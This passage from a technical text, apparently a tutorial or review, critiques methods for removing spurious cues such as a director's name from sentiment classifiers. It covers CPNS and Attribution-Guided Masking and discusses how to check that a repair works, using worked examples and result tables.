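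Each of these cues always matched its label in training, which is an extreme case. Chew and colleagues found that neighbours also drift when a cue matches 80% or 90% of the time, but they report accuracy only for the perfect cues. They also did not test whether the repair works for "spielberg". The penalties limit changes to genuine cues too, so choosing their strength well requires some texts where the spurious cue fails. This approach also cannot remove an association that the network learned in pretraining, as it might have for a famous actor.

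### Training on necessary and sufficient words

A more selective approach is to sort the words first and then treat the two groups differently. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, do this with estimates of necessity and sufficiency, the two probabilities used earlier to separate "Spielberg" from "not". Their method, CPNS, has five steps:

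1. Train an ordinary classifier and take the words that receive the most attention as candidates.
2. For each candidate, estimate the probability of a positive label with the word (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀), given the rest of the text.
3. Compute the word's necessity and sufficiency from these probabilities.
4. Rank the candidates by a weighted sum of the two. Treat those at the top as genuine and the rest as spurious. In the tests of these settings, equal weights and a cut-off of 20% worked best.
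5. Train a new classifier with an extra loss. This pulls the representation of each text towards that of a copy without the spurious words and pushes it away from that of a copy without the genuine ones.

For a word that favours the positive label, the formulas in the third step simplify to

necessity = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁, averaged over positive texts

sufficiency = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀), averaged over negative texts

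The signs in the paper's formula for the extra loss are reversed relative to its diagram. As printed, the formula would train the classifier to ignore genuine words, so it is presumably a misprint.

Cheng and colleagues chose necessity and sufficiency because a word's average effect shrinks when other words express the same opinion. In Kindle reviews, the average effect of a positive word was 0.55 when the rest of the sentence contained as many positive words as negative ones, but 0.24 when it contained three more positive words than negative ones. However, necessity shrinks too, as with "dull" in a review full of complaints. In "The film is excellent and marvellous", suppose *p*₁ is 0.99 and *p*₀ is 0.90. The effect of "excellent" is 0.09, and its necessity is 0.09/0.99, which is also about 0.09. Sufficiency is less affected, but adding one "excellent" to a long hostile review may not change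 much either.

The formulas also assume that a word never favours different labels in different contexts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that negation breaks this assumption. "Excellent" favours the positive label in most sentences but not after "hardly".

They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT, on food reviews, IMDB or SST-2, then tested each classifier on the other two datasets. CPNS was more accurate than all the other methods, including Wang and Culotta's matching, in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Its average gain over ordinary training was 2.0 points. Accuracy on the training domain also rose, by an average of 1.1 points.

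Removing a spurious cue that still works on the original data would not be expected to improve results on that data, so a gain on both kinds of data may mean that the extra loss term helps training in general. Running the same procedure with randomly chosen "genuine" words would show how much of the gain depends on how the words are sorted.

The choice of test data also limits the conclusions. IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews, so Spielberg's name could remain useful when a classifier trained on one is tested on the other. 79% of the food reviews are positive, so a classifier can gain accuracy on them just by predicting "positive" more often.

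### Penalising high attribution scores

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, use attribution during training instead of preparing a list of words. Attribution-Guided Masking (AGM) starts by multiplying the gradient of the loss by each token's representation in RoBERTa's final layer. It flags tokens whose absolute score is above the 75th percentile for that text, then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

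penalty = λ × average of (score)² over the flagged tokens

with λ = 0.1. An optional second loss uses text in which a language model has replaced the flagged tokens. It trains the classifier to represent the original and the replacement similarly. Harkare and colleagues recommend leaving this part out because it made little difference, so despite its name the recommended version doesn't train on masked text.

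The penalty could fall mainly on genuine cues. For the invented classifier used earlier, gradient times input gives "Spielberg" a score of 0.4 and "dull" a score of −3.6. Using the gradient of the loss instead multiplies both scores by the same factor, so if AGM flags both words, the penalty on "dull" is (3.6/0.4)² = 81 times the penalty on "Spielberg".

That common factor is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct label, so it approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident and correct. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the classifier more confident, without changing which words it relies on.

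For its optional loss, AGM keeps a replacement text only if the classifier's prediction stays the same, which would usually exclude a change from "dull" to "superb". But this check doesn't use the correct label, and it has no effect on the penalty, so the recommended version has nothing that specifically protects genuine cues.

### Whether AGM spares "dull"

Harkare and colleagues trained on three of four sources (IMDB, Amazon reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested on the fourth. When trained on the three kinds of review, the full version of AGM averaged an F1 score of 0.950 on those same sources, compared with 0.951 for ordinary RoBERTa models trained on each source separately. AGM evidently didn't erase enough genuine cues to ruin the classifier. However, a penalty too weak to change much would give the same result, and a classifier could lose many opinion words and still do well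 on long reviews.

Results on the fourth source don't show a clear benefit. The table compares the full version of AGM with ordinary RoBERTa trained on the best single source, by F1 score averaged over eight seeds.

| Test source | AGM, trained on the other three sources | Ordinary RoBERTa, best single source |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.903 | 0.909 (Amazon) |
| Amazon | 0.935 | 0.938 (IMDB) |
| Hotel reviews | 0.881 | 0.905 (Amazon) |
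| Tweets | 0.706 | 0.710 (Amazon) |

Choosing the best single source after seeing the results favours ordinary RoBERTa, although Amazon was the best choice for all three of the other sources. The main results compare AGM with ordinary RoBERTa's average over single sources, including poor ones. Training ordinary RoBERTa on the same three sources as AGM would be fairer.

They also rank methods by the absolute difference between the F1 scores on the training sources and the test source. This measure can be misleading because it counts a higher score on the test source as a gap. With Amazon as the test source, AGM scored 0.914 on its training sources and 0.935 on Amazon, a gap of 0.021.

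The best evidence for using attribution comes from comparing AGM with a control that flagged random tokens. On tweets, the gap was 0.244 with AGM and 0.261 with random tokens, a difference of less than two standard errors. On the three kinds of review, random tokens did about as well as AGM.

Attribution maps of a few tweets show lower scores for usernames and slang after training with AGM. But the maps use the same kind of score that the penalty reduces, so they can't independently confirm that the classifier relies less on those tokens. Changing the usernames and recording the predictions could test this independently. To find out whether AGM leaves the classifier's reliance on "dull" intact, one could replace "dull" with "Danish" and compare the effect on predictions before and after retraining. A safer design would penalise only words that people have marked as spurious.

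### Confirming the repair

A retrained classifier may have learned to ignore only the particular words used in retraining. One way to check is to divide the suspect names into two groups, retrain against one, and apply the same swaps to both. In this invented example, each number is the average change in the sentiment score *s*, ignoring its direction.

| Edit | Before retraining | After retraining |
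|---|---|---|
| Replace a director's name used in retraining | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Replace a director's name held out of retraining | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Replace "dull" with "Danish" | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The classifier still uses "dull", as it should, but it also still uses directors' names that were not in the retraining list.

Averages can hide overcorrection when a classifier is retrained against a cue. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty when they applied IRM to the actors' names they had planted in reviews. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier lost when a review contained the misleading name. The last column combines results for reviews with no planted name, a helpful name and a misleading name.

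| IRM penalty | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Average loss | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 73.9% |
| 10 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 74.5% |
| 75 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 | 72.6% |
| 100 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 | 70.4% |

The strongest penalty has the lowest average loss, but only because the "negative" actor's name now shifts predictions in the opposite direction, which makes the classifier more accurate on positive reviews. Pooled accuracy is also a poor guide, because helpful names offset some of the harm from misleading ones. It barely differs between no penalty and a penalty of 10, although the classifier trained with the penalty relies less on the names.

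A new cue can also replace the old one. After Serrano and colleagues balanced single words by giving some training examples more weight, two-word phrases became less balanced. Reweighting also can't make the examples more varied. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To give the three labels equal weight for this word, each of those 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction, and a model could memorise them. So after removing a director's name, it is worth repeating the word counts on any reweighted data and the attribution analysis on the new classifier, looking especially for actors, film titles and phrases associated with that director.

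Accuracy on the original and other data should appear side by side, with separate figures for texts where the cue helps and where it misleads. Training with several seeds is necessary because results on other data can vary widely between runs. In Harkare and colleagues' experiments, one competing method's F1 score on tweets had a standard deviation of 0.036. Two runs of that method would typically differ by about 0.04, more than twice the difference between AGM and its random control.
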